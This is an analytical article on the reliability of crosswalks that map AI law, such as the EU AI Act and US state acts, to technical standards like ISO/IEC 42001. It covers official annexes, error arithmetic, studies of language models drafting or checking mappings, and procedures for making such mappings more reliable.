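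CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting for compliance* (2025), a webinar on medical devices, describes a rejected link. A clause in a draft standard required enough instructions for users to interpret a test result correctly. The committee claimed that this covered an EU legal requirement on the format, content, legibility and location of labels and instructions, which must also suit the training and knowledge of the intended users. The reviewers concluded that the clause didn't address the requirement because it gave no technical specification for any of these. The link would pass under the loose rule, since both texts are about instructions. A manufacturer that relied on it for a presumption of conformity could have supplied complete instructions in language its users couldn't follow.

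A match in wording can be just as misleading. In another example from the webinar, the standard and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation define "risk" identically, but the definition uses the word "harm", which has a narrower meaning in the Regulation. A mapper who compared only the definitions of risk would miss the difference.

The reviewers don't always agree. The improvements listed in the webinar include faster resolution of "discrepancies in assessments", more training to increase consistency, and keeping the same reviewer from one assessment to the next where possible. The slides don't give a figure for how often reviewers differ. Keeping the same reviewer spares a committee from conflicting instructions, but it also hides disagreement, because nobody finds out what a different reviewer would have decided.

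In *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE argues that whether a standard "sufficiently covers the requirement" is a subjective question that reviewers shouldn't ask. It wants the Commission to presume that a standard's content is adequate because national standards bodies have already voted for it. DIGITALEUROPE traces the tighter reviews to the 2016 *James Elliott* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

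DIGITALEUROPE is right that reviewers could disagree about what is sufficient. But a vote after years of discussion is evidence that the members could settle their differences, and some of them represent companies that will have to comply. If reviewers stopped asking whether the clauses are sufficient, nobody independent of the drafting would check the judgment that the presumption depends on. Adding a second reviewer would address the complaint better than ending the review.

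Outsiders also have trouble seeing how the drafters reach their decisions. A complaint to the European Ombudsman about the committee writing the AI Act's standards questioned which transparency rules apply to the standards organisations and how diverse the committee's experts are. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

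EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from October that would put standards developed under EU law in free repositories, so that anyone could check a mapping against the clause it cites. The proposal would also allow interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is being prepared. That could help companies waiting for AI standards, but if these documents get less review, it would give legal weight to less thoroughly checked mappings. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

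### When the annex changed and the standard didn't

Makers of medical devices have already had to deal with an official crosswalk that turned against them. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The European edition of 2012, EN ISO 14971:2012, kept the main text of the 2007 international standard unchanged. Its new annexes, however, listed seven ways in which that text fell short of EU law on medical devices, including these:

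| Under the standard's main text | Under the directive, as the annex interpreted it |
|---|---|
| A manufacturer may disregard negligible risks | It must reduce every risk, whatever its size |
| It may stop when a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which can take cost into account | It must reduce risks "as far as possible", without regard to cost |
| It may count information for users as a way of controlling risk | It must inform users about remaining risks but can't count this as reducing them further |

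A manufacturer could follow every clause exactly as before and find that the same work no longer supported the same claim, even though the directives hadn't changed. Either the earlier official mapping had been too generous, or the new one was too strict.

Many manufacturers rewrote their procedures and reviewed the risk files of products already on sale. Some objected that a duty to reduce risk regardless of cost has no obvious stopping point, because almost any device could be made slightly safer. Notified bodies had to judge the revised files. In October 2014, more than two years after the new edition came out, a group of them issued a consensus paper on how to apply the annexes, which suggests they hadn't all been applying them the same way.

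Legislators settled part of the argument in the 2017 Medical Devices Regulation. Under its Annex I, reducing risks "as far as possible" means doing so without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A new edition of the standard followed in 2019, and the Commission cited it in 2022 with annexes written for the new law.

The episode fits the usual limits on a presumption of conformity. The MDCG's *Guidance on Standardisation for Medical Devices* (2021), from the EU's coordination group for medical devices, confines the presumption to the legal requirements a cited standard aims to cover. Even DIGITALEUROPE, which wants easier citation, accepts that the law's essential requirements take precedence over a cited standard and that a manufacturer must check whether the standard covers all of its product's risks. A provider using EN 18286 will have to read the annex as well as the clauses, and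 reread the annex whenever the standard or the Act changes.

### What does following the Code of Practice prove?

Following the Code gives no presumption of conformity, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* correctly states. *Regulating AI Agents* is wrong on this point. Article 53(4) of the Act allows providers of general-purpose models to "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but it gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with harmonised standards. Article 55(2) sets the same rules for models with systemic risk. The Code itself states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

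Signing the Code still helps a provider more than a private crosswalk does. The Commission and the board of member-state representatives found the Code adequate in August 2025, so a signatory doesn't have to defend its choice of measures from scratch. The Commission has also said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and Article 101 requires it to take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

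The remaining link is between the company's framework and the Code's measures. The Commission's adequacy assessment covers the measures, not any company's claim to have met them. If a provider maps its own policy to Measure 2.1 and wrongly concludes that three risk categories are enough, signing the Code doesn't correct the mistake.

### Defences and penalties in US states

Some US states have given the AI RMF and similar documents a limited legal role. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile of the AI RMF for generative AI, or with another recognised risk management framework for AI. Following the framework alone isn't a defence. The state attorney general enforces the act, with penalties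 of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure.

The Texas defence doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001. A defendant could argue that the standard counts as a recognised framework, and an opponent could reply that it is a standard for managing an organisation. They could also dispute what "substantially complies" means. A company relying on a crosswalk from ISO/IEC 42001 to the AI RMF would therefore have to defend the crosswalk's links in court. Because the defence requires the most recent version of the NIST profile, the company might also have to redo those links after NIST's revision.

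Colorado's original AI act, from 2024, came closer to writing a crosswalk into law. A company that found and cured its own violation had a defence if it otherwise complied with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. It could instead use another recognised framework whose standards were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the act's requirements. That comparison is a judgement about the relationship type of a link, and the company had the burden of proving it to the attorney general. Colorado has since replaced the act, so tables that still list this defence are out of date.

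California's SB 53 offers no such defence. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards, and the attorney general can sue for fines of up to $1 million. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A documented mapping might help to show that a mistaken statement was reasonable, though a table without reasons would be less useful.

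Few private crosswalks have official approval, but one part of SB 53 lets officials approve a mapping in advance. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules on reporting serious AI incidents as substantially equivalent to the state's rules, or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead.

The person who decides whether a mapping is good enough is different in each system:

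| What the company relies on | What it gains | Who can reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its own crosswalk from ISO/IEC 42001 to the AI Act | An argument for its technical file | National authorities, a notified body if one is involved, and courts |
| EN 18286 | A presumption for the quality management duties covered | The same bodies; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw the citation |
| The Code of Practice | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | The Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice |
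| A recognised framework in Texas | Part of a defence | The attorney general, by suing, and then a court |
| Its own framework under SB 53 | No defence; the company must follow it | The attorney general, by suing, and then a court |

A consultant who made the crosswalk, or an auditor who relied on it to issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, can give evidence to these decision-makers but can't bind them.

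### How errors add up

Suppose one team records 40 links, each asserting that meeting a clause is enough to meet a duty, and each link has an 85% chance of being right. The 85% is purely illustrative, because nobody has measured the figure for an AI crosswalk. The expected number of wrong links is then:

40 × (1 − 0.85) = 6

If each of the 40 links has an 85% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.85⁴⁰, or about 1 in 670. A compliance claim that depends on every link would almost certainly include at least one error, although a claim about a single duty may still be correct.

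Many claims also need a second step. The team links a legal duty to a clause of the standard, then links the clause to a control that the company operates, such as a monthly test for bias. If each step has the same 85% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is:

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

This is the probability that both links are correct, not that the company complies. Correct links establish compliance only if each one asserts that meeting one provision is sufficient to meet the next. If the links only record an overlap, both can be correct even when the company's control has nothing to do with the duty.

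EY's figures allow a rough check on the 85%. If a typical Annex Z had 40 links with independent errors, and a reviewer failed it for a single bad link, a 42% failure rate would mean that each link was right about 98.6% of the time. At 85%, virtually every annex would fail. Committees drafting official annexes may therefore do considerably better than 85% per link, though this depends on how many links an annex has and whether reviewers catch every error. Private crosswalks usually go through no comparable review.

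Independence is the least realistic assumption. One team tends to apply the same interpretation throughout a table. If it believes that a company-wide procedure satisfies a duty about a particular system, it will record every link that depends on that belief, and all of those links will be right or wrong together. Suppose the 40 links depend on four such interpretations, with ten links each, and the team has an 85% chance of getting each interpretation right:

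| | 40 independent links | Four interpretations, ten links each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong links | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of no wrong links | 0.15% | 52% |
| Chance of ten or more wrong links | 7% | 48% |

The average is the same, but the team now has a good chance of producing a perfect table and an almost equal chance of producing one that is at least a quarter wrong. A company that buys one crosswalk can't tell which it has. Clustered errors are also more dangerous, since ten wrong links about testing could leave a whole article of the Act unaddressed, while neighbouring controls are more likely to partly fill the gaps left by scattered errors.

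A correlation *r* between the two steps makes the chain look slightly better. The chance that both are right is 0.7225 + 0.1275*r*, which is about 0.79 when *r* is 0.5 and 0.85 when the steps always succeed or fail together. This improvement is little reassurance, because a team that gets the first step wrong will build the second on the same misunderstanding.

The bigger problem with relying on one team is that its errors are harder to catch. If an independent second mapper is also 85% accurate on yes-or-no questions, both will be wrong on only about one of the 40 links (40 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.9), and their other errors will show up as disagreements. A colleague who shares the first mapper's interpretations could approve all six of that mapper's errors.

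### Have claims failed because the mapping was wrong?

No public decision appears to have rejected an AI compliance claim because of a faulty crosswalk. This isn't very reassuring, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and a company that discovers a bad link has little reason to publicise it. The clearest cases come from other areas of EU law and involve official mappings.

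In 2016 the European Commission decided that the Privacy Shield scheme gave Europeans' personal data adequate protection in the United States, and more than 5,000 companies certified that they followed its principles. In July 2020 the EU Court of Justice annulled the decision because US surveillance law didn't provide protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. A company could have followed every principle and still lost its legal basis for transferring data. The Commission had compared two legal systems rather than a law and a standard, but the companies were relying on someone else's judgment of equivalence, as anyone who relies on another team's mapping does.

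A second case involved EN 474-1, the harmonised general safety standard for earth-moving machinery such as excavators. In January 2015 the Commission restricted its citation of the standard, excluding the clause on what the operator can see from the presumption of conformity, after objections that the clause didn't satisfy the law's safety requirements. The rest of the standard kept its legal effect, so the crosswalk had a wrong link but was otherwise usable.

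Other well-known failures look similar but have different causes. The French company PIP sold breast implants under a valid certificate while filling them with industrial silicone and hiding this from its German auditor. A better mapping of standards to law wouldn't have prevented that fraud. The US retailer Target held a certificate for the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, a few months before it disclosed that thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers. Its monitoring software had raised alerts, but staff didn't act on them in time. The standard requires companies to monitor their networks and respond to alerts, so the failure was mainly that Target carried out the right control poorly.

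To separate these causes, an investigator can ask whether the company would have met its duty if it had done exactly what the linked clause requires. For the excavators the answer is no, which points to the mapping. For PIP and Target the answer is probably yes, which points to the company's conduct. The California attorney general's allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies is also about conduct. Even if a court accepts it, that won't show whether anyone had mapped those policies to the law correctly.

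Wrong links in a crosswalk become a risk when the table is reused. Six wrong links out of 40 do little harm in a planning table if someone reads the legal text before the company makes a claim, and a compliance manager could fairly point out that most crosswalks never reach a court. But a row intended as a starting point can end up marked "done" when a different employee copies it into an audit file, particularly if the table has no column for the relationship type. Under Article 47 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up a declaration of conformity and take responsibility for it, so a wrong link in a reused table would become the provider's error, whoever made it.

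## Can language models make or check a crosswalk reliably?

A language model that drafts or checks a crosswalk may give the same answer every time, agree with experts, or be correct, and it can do any one of these without the others. No published study appears to have measured all three on a crosswalk between AI law and a technical standard, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as judging documentation or answering legal questions.

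### Repeating an answer

Researchers can test consistency by running the same prompt several times. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) did this with models that generated digital product records for EU rules on batteries and sustainable products. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 7B were perfectly consistent at every level of prompt context. Claude Sonnet 4.6's consistency score fell to 0.77 with medium context and returned to 1.00 with high context. But only 5% of the records generated with high context were valid in the required technical format.

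A model can be consistent without being accurate. For example, it could link Article 9 to the same wrong clause ten times out of ten. Consistency still matters, because a company can't defend a link that disappears when someone reruns the prompt.

### Agreeing with experts

Marino and colleagues had ten models from 2024 and 2025 score the same 120 documentation excerpts that their legal annotators had scored for compliance with the AI Act. They compared each model's scores with the median of the three expert scores. Agreement, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts.

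Some models scored the excerpts too high. o3 mini scored above the experts' median on 54.2% of the excerpts and below it on only 1.7%. GPT-4o ranked the excerpts almost as well as Gemini, but its scores were nearly half a point too high on average. Prompting GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its bias but made its other three results worse. A model that scores too high would probably record too many links as sufficient when drafting a crosswalk, and prompting it to be harsher may not fix that.

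The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.651, so Gemini might seem to agree with the experts better than they agreed among themselves. The comparison isn't fair, because a median removes some of each expert's individual error. Suppose each expert's score combines a view they all share with some personal error, and any two experts' scores have a correlation *r* of 0.65. The average of three experts is then easier to match than any one of them:

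- A fourth expert, no better than the others, would have a correlation of *r* × √(3 / (1 + 2*r*)) with the average, or about 0.74.
- A model that reproduced the shared view exactly would reach √(3*r* / (1 + 2*r*)), or about 0.92.

Medians and kappa behave somewhat differently, but the advantage has the same source. A fairer test would compare both the model and a fourth expert against the same median.

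Even a perfect match with the experts wouldn't prove that a model was legally correct, since all three experts could share a misreading that a court would reject. The test may also have been easier than real work, because a language model wrote the excerpts, often with a deliberate fault, and other models may find such faults more easily than those in a real company's files.

A more recent comparison shows how agreement can look impressive when there is little to disagree about. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rate the same 37 AI Act requirements as their five ethics experts, following the same guideline. They counted how often the model and the majority of experts both gave a high rating or both gave a low one:

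| Judgment | Claude matched the majority | A judge that always gave high ratings would match |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Completeness | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Clarity | 31 of 37 | 35 of 37 |
| Specific to the system | 30 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

Claude did no better than automatic approval on the first two judgments and worse on the others. It missed both requirements that the majority found unclear. It was more useful on specificity than it appears from the totals, because it objected to seven requirements, including all six that at least one expert had objected to. However, the guideline contained a worked example of this kind of fault, which may have influenced both the experts and the model. The researchers ran the model only once, so its consistency is unknown.

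### Being right about the law

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight systems on 110 questions about the AI Act. Five were specialist assistants and two were versions of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the second quarter of 2026. Experts wrote up to five criteria for the answer to each question, and another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each answer met them. GPT-5.5 met every criterion on about 89% of the questions. Two specialist assistants had higher overall scores, mainly because their answers were shorter and their references more precise, but they were about as accurate as GPT-5.5.

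All eight systems were better at finding the right article than the right part of it. GPT-5.5 with web search cited 99.1% of the expected articles and annexes, but only 89.7% of the expected references when the paragraph or point also had to match. After a long conversation and a warning from the user that its answer might contain hallucinations, it cited 82.3% of the expected references at that level of detail. This matters for crosswalks because a provider referred only to Article 9 as a whole could miss the requirement in paragraph 9 to consider children.

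The answer key may be wrong on some of the questions that nearly every system failed. One question is whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The key requires a clear no, and answers such as "not necessarily" failed in 45 of 48 judgments. But under the Act, a system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, so "not necessarily" looks like the better answer. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a clear no may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

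Another question is about duties for AI systems that interact directly with people. The answer key lists Articles 50(1) and 50(4), and none of the 16 answers cited both. Article 50(4) concerns deepfakes and some AI-generated text, so omitting it wasn't obviously wrong.

Other failures were real, including those on a question about a contractor that adapts a vendor's system and puts it into service under its own brand. In 39 of 48 judgments, the answer failed to point to both the provider's duties in Article 16 and the deployer's in Article 26. A crosswalk with the same omission could leave out all of one role's duties.

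Classifying the relationship between two rules is closer to making a crosswalk link. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a pilot test built from 101 comparisons of US and EU drug requirements. A model has to decide whether the two regulators agree, whether they diverge, or whether one is silent on the point. Methods that only tested whether one text logically follows from the other couldn't detect silence. In a crosswalk, silence appears as a blank row, which is often what a compliance team most needs to see.

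### What fixed rules can check

Some developers let a model propose links and use ordinary software to reject bad ones. Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, apply this design to 26 requirements from cybersecurity standards and the EU's data protection law, but not the AI Act. Their software accepts a proposed link only if it passes three checks:

1. Both requirements exist in the database.
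2. The relationship type is on the permitted list.
3. The link is consistent with mappings that NIST has published.

The first check catches invented clause numbers, and the second catches invented labels. Neither tests whether meeting one provision is enough to meet the other. If a model linked Article 9 to clause 7.2, on competence, and labelled them "equal", the link would pass both checks as long as "equal" was a permitted label.

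Only the third check concerns the substance of a link, and it relies on NIST's judgment. It can't detect an error in NIST's mapping, and it could reject a correct link that NIST left out. When Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their own mappings with NIST's, four matched exactly and the other three pointed to different controls in the same family. Requiring an exact match would have rejected those three. For the AI Act, the annex to EN 18286 could serve as a reference, but only for quality management.

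The rules always give the same verdict on a given proposal, but the model's proposals may vary between runs. The software can measure how stable the accepted links are across runs, but the researchers haven't yet reported a result.

### Drafted one day and reviewed the next

One person can now publish a crosswalk quickly. For example, Saxton published two tables that link the AI Adoption Controls Framework, a set of controls for organisations that use AI, to the EU AI Act (Saxton, 2026, *EU AI Act*) and to ISO/IEC 42001 (Saxton, 2026, *ISO/IEC 42001*). According to both tables, the author drafted the links with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed them the next day.

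| | AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 31 | 65 |
| Met directly by a control | 17 | 48 |
| Met partly | 13 | 17 |
| Out of scope | 1 | 0 |
| High confidence | 26 | 54 |
| Medium confidence | 5 | 11 |
| Low confidence | 0 | 0 |

The tables are more informative than many crosswalks because they mark each link as direct or partial, and many rows have a note explaining the choice. The row for Article 25, which covers when an organisation becomes a provider, has only partial links and lists one missing element, written agreements with component suppliers. The row for Article 6 is rated medium confidence because deciding whether a system is high-risk is a legal judgement.

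Some of the confident entries are still debatable. The row for Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI, lists a high-confidence direct link to a control for screening proposed uses. An organisation could screen every proposal and still approve a banned use by mistake, so a mapper using the strict rule would call this link partial.

If the author reviewed all 96 items in one eight-hour day, each would have had an average of five minutes, and the row for Article 26(5) alone has six links. The tables don't show how many of the drafted links the author changed. It would take an independent check to tell what share of the high-confidence entries are right.

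Self-review isn't unusual. One curator made and reviewed all the mappings in *AppSec Core* (2026), a model of secure software practices, and nobody has measured whether a second expert would agree with them. Still, the mappings matched an outside reference far better than links based on automatic text similarity did, so careful mapping by one person can be valuable.

A confidence label is more useful if it triggers further checking. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* used models to help extract 471 of its 587 legal provisions. A researcher checked every proposed value against the original law, and a second researcher reviewed any record marked as low confidence. The second review gives no extra protection against errors in records that the first researcher was sure about.

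### Do people improve the links a machine proposes?

Long before language models, software engineers studied this question in requirements tracing, which links each requirement for a program to items such as the tests that check it. In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues gave 84 students lists of proposed links between 32 requirements and 17 tests. The researchers' answer key had 23 links. They varied the lists' precision (the share of listed links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links that are on the list), then measured how the students' reviews changed both. The changes below are in percentage points.

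| Starting list | Students | Change in precision | Change in recall | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | +38 | +34 | 65% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | +21 | −11 | 61% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | −15 | +24 | 53% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | −2 | −7 | 64% |

The students' review greatly improved the worst lists and made the best ones slightly worse. Part of this is unavoidable, since a nearly perfect list has little room to improve. But students who started with good lists finished with about the same recall as those who started with the worst, so a better draft didn't lead to a more complete final list. No student recovered the whole answer key, although together they found every correct link.

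Fourteen students reported putting most of their effort into checking the proposed links. Their recall fell by an average of 24 points because they rejected many correct links. Experience made no significant difference, but all the participants were students, so this is weak evidence about senior lawyers. *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (2018) attributes the fall in recall to slow, deliberate reasoning, which leads people to reconsider and reject correct answers.

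People can also trust AI suggestions too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Correcting a crosswalk link takes much more effort than accepting it, since the reviewer may have to buy the standard, read the clause and write a new explanation.

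Language models also miss links. *TraceLLM* (2026) used them for requirements tracing and found about 60–70% of the true links. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects the proposed links would not see the rest. To find them, the reviewer has to read both documents, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

### Why several models can be wrong together

A company might replace the second human mapper with a second model, or ask several models and keep the majority answer. Both approaches work well if the mappers' errors are independent. Three mappers who are each right 85% of the time would produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. If they always made the same errors, the majority would be right only 85% of the time.

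Different language models often make the same errors. On the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing better models doesn't remove the overlap.

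*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If the models are equally accurate, averaging their three forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Legal mapping is a very different task, but models from different companies could also share errors in a crosswalk because they learn from much of the same public text, including vendors' crosswalks and summaries of ISO/IEC 42001. If many of those sources match Article 9 to the standard's risk assessment clause because the titles are similar, several models could confidently repeat the match.

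Disagreement between models is still useful. In the Colombian test, the majority was often wrong, but at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers were probably lucky, given the number of models, but a reviewer who saw the minority answers would have had the right one to consider.

Combining different kinds of evidence may help more than adding models. In *Closing the Chain*, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) linked cyberattack techniques to security tasks that could stop them, with 14,819 possible pairs. They considered such mapping subjective, so they used a language model as only one of four strategies. The others drew on chains of existing mappings, the frameworks themselves and reports of real attacks. These sources can share errors too, especially if the model was trained on a published mapping, but a model's misreading of a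 clause is less likely to reappear in a report of a real attack.

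## What makes a crosswalk more reliable?

No published study appears to have tested a complete procedure for making reliable crosswalks between AI law and technical standards. The evidence for the nine steps below varies in strength and comes mostly from similar tasks.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the versions and purpose | Mappers use different texts or answer different questions | Both caused differences between published crosswalks |
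| 2. Write the codebook | Mappers split texts differently or set different thresholds for a link | Vikström's medical coders, who shared rules, agreed far more than three firms that didn't, though the firms had a looser task |
| 3. Train on a pilot sample | Mappers misunderstand the rules | Weak: practice alone didn't reliably raise agreement among Russell and Moncaleano's teachers |
| 4. Map independently | Mappers defer to each other, which hides disagreement | A basic condition for measuring reliability |
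| 5. Measure agreement | Nobody knows where the disagreements are | Marino and colleagues traced much of theirs to two annotators |
| 6. Revise the rules | The rules are unclear or incomplete | Agreement among Vikström's coders rose from 69% to 83% as they added rules, though practice may explain some of the rise |
| 7. Test on fresh provisions | The new rules may fit only the provisions that mappers discussed | Sound reasoning, but no measured effect |
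| 8. Adjudicate | Slips, missing facts and open legal questions remain | Discussion raised agreement among the teachers but barely changed their overall verdicts |
| 9. Publish the original judgments | A single final table hides disagreement | In Marino's study, a median score of 5 concealed a score of 1 |

### Before the mapping starts

A crosswalk should give the number and date of each legal text and the edition of each standard, because a law's name alone doesn't identify the version. In 2026, "the Digital Omnibus" could mean the Commission's proposal, the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in March, or the text it adopted in June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms that the June text replaced the March amendments and matches the final regulation. Butt and colleagues describe the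 proposal, which tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, whereas the final law sets fixed dates.

Scarfone and colleagues suggest stating the mapping's purpose in a sentence that covers who will use it, why, and which types of provision it compares. For the AI Act, this could read: "Providers of high-risk systems need to know which duties in Articles 9 to 15 they will always meet by conforming to ISO/IEC 42001:2023." From the word "always", mappers know to use the strict rule.

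The codebook then needs a rule for provisions so broad that they relate to almost everything. Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan (2025) ran into this problem in *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®'s Mitigations*, which links the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to a catalogue of defences against cyberattacks. They initially disagreed mainly about confidentiality, integrity and availability, three goals that nearly any security measure serves. They agreed to use these three only if no other requirement fitted. An AI codebook could treat clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001, on documented information, the same way.

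Mappers also need a way to record that they found no link. In NIST's template for cybersecurity and privacy mappings, Keller and colleagues tell mappers in that case to leave the row blank except for the provision's identifier. Writing "none" and a reason would take a few seconds and show that the mapper had considered the provision.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend mapping a representative sample first and asking other experts to review it, which they say reduces individual bias, though they report no measurements of the effect. A better pilot would have every mapper map the sample separately before discussing it. The sample could include a precise duty such as automatic logging, a vague one such as "appropriate" accuracy, and one with no counterpart in the standard, such as CE marking. The last would show whether mappers are willing to leave a duty unlinked.

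### From separate answers to one table

In the main round, each mapper works from the full texts, answers every question and gives a reason for each link. The team saves these answers before anyone compares them, then calculates agreement for each duty and overall. If disagreements cluster around one duty, the problem is probably that duty or the rule for it, not one mapper's threshold.

After revising the rules, the team tests them on duties it hasn't discussed. New mappers who have only the written codebook would provide a stronger test, since the original team may remember things it never wrote down. The team should choose its target score and the maximum number of rounds in advance, because if it keeps testing small samples, it may eventually pass by luck.

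An adjudicator who didn't do the mapping can then sort the remaining disagreements by cause. The adjudicator corrects slips and sends mappers who lacked a fact back to the full text. If the codebook has a gap, the team adds a rule and applies it to the finished rows too. If the law supports more than one reading, the adjudicator should record the dispute instead of choosing a side. Removing the mappers' names from their written reasons would make it harder to defer to the most senior mapper.

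The team publishes the final table with the codebook, each mapper's original answers, the mappers' agreement on each duty and the adjudicator's changes. Butt and colleagues already keep a log of why they accepted each match and which source takes precedence. The log lets readers challenge their reasoning, but it can't show how often a second team would have reasoned differently.

### How much does averaging help?

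When several mappers score how fully each clause satisfies a duty, averaging their scores cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, estimates the gain:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one mapper's scores, k is the number of mappers and R is the reliability of their average. The formula treats a share r of the variation in each mapper's scores as a view common to all the mappers, and the rest as that mapper's own error. Averaging leaves the common view unchanged and divides the variance of the errors by k. For three mappers with a reliability of 0.65 each:

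R = (3 × 0.65) / (1 + 2 × 0.65) = 1.95 / 2.30 ≈ 0.85

The formula assumes that the mappers are equally reliable, that they score the same links under the same rules and that their errors are unrelated. If two of them work for the same firm and share its habits, their errors are probably related and the real gain is smaller. The formula also applies to averaged scores and doesn't give the chance that a majority vote on a yes-or-no link is correct.

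A larger problem is that the common view may be wrong. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.65 comes from a misreading that all the mappers share, such as counting risks to the company as risks to the public, and only 0.50 comes from the correct answer. If the misreading is unrelated to the correct answer, averaging has these effects:

| Mappers | Reliability of the average | Share of variation due to the correct answer |
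|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.77 |

With enough mappers, the average becomes perfectly reliable, but nearly a quarter of its variation still comes from the misreading. If every mapper also scored every link one point too high, the average would be one point too high, and no agreement statistic would detect the error.

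The table also shows that the second mapper adds more reliability than the next three together. A team that can afford only a few mappers might do better to choose people with different backgrounds, such as a lawyer, an engineer and an auditor. They would probably agree less often, but would also be less likely to make the same mistake.

### Public comment, joint crosswalks and Delphi panels

NIST has a formal review process for mappings to its cybersecurity and privacy documents. As Keller and colleagues describe it, the mapper posts the mapping on a public website, and NIST screens it for completeness and accuracy. The public then has 30 days to comment, and the mapper has another 30 to respond. NIST may consult outside experts, for example if it disagrees with how the mapper resolved a comment. Anyone can still send comments after NIST lists the mapping as final.

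This is more demanding than the staff check that NIST describes for the AI RMF crosswalks on its website. But no step requires a second mapper to start from the two original documents. Commenters react to a draft, so they can easily overlook missing links. For example, NIST released its 2023 crosswalk for ISO/IEC 23894 as a draft for comment, but the clause on risk evaluation was missing until the 2025 revision.

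Governments have also made crosswalks together. NIST lists one from October 2023 between the AI RMF and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, and another from May 2025 that covers NIST's generative AI profile. NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute produced a terminology crosswalk in April 2024 and a concept crosswalk that September. Starting with terminology makes sense because mappers can't compare two provisions until they know whether the terms in them mean the same thing.

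Each government knows its own document well, so a joint team should make fewer mistakes about what either text means, which would make the crosswalk more valid. But a joint crosswalk is negotiated, and both sides may want to show that their approaches are compatible. It would provide evidence of reliability only if each side first mapped the documents separately and published its draft. NIST's list gives dates and providers for these crosswalks but no first drafts or agreement scores. The crosswalks also link voluntary documents, so they don't address whether a clause satisfies a legal duty.

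Ruohonen and colleagues' study shows how negotiation can make agreement look better than it is. One author made all the initial links, the other two raised objections, and the three settled their differences. They recorded only four disagreements over links between the law and the catalogue and called their agreement very good. However, the other two had seen the first author's links, so their judgments weren't independent. The final consensus is even less informative, because co-authors generally have to agree on what they publish.

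A Delphi panel can produce both independent judgments and consensus. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s. Experts first answer separately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers over one or more further rounds. Only the first-round answers are independent, so the facilitator has to keep them to measure reliability.

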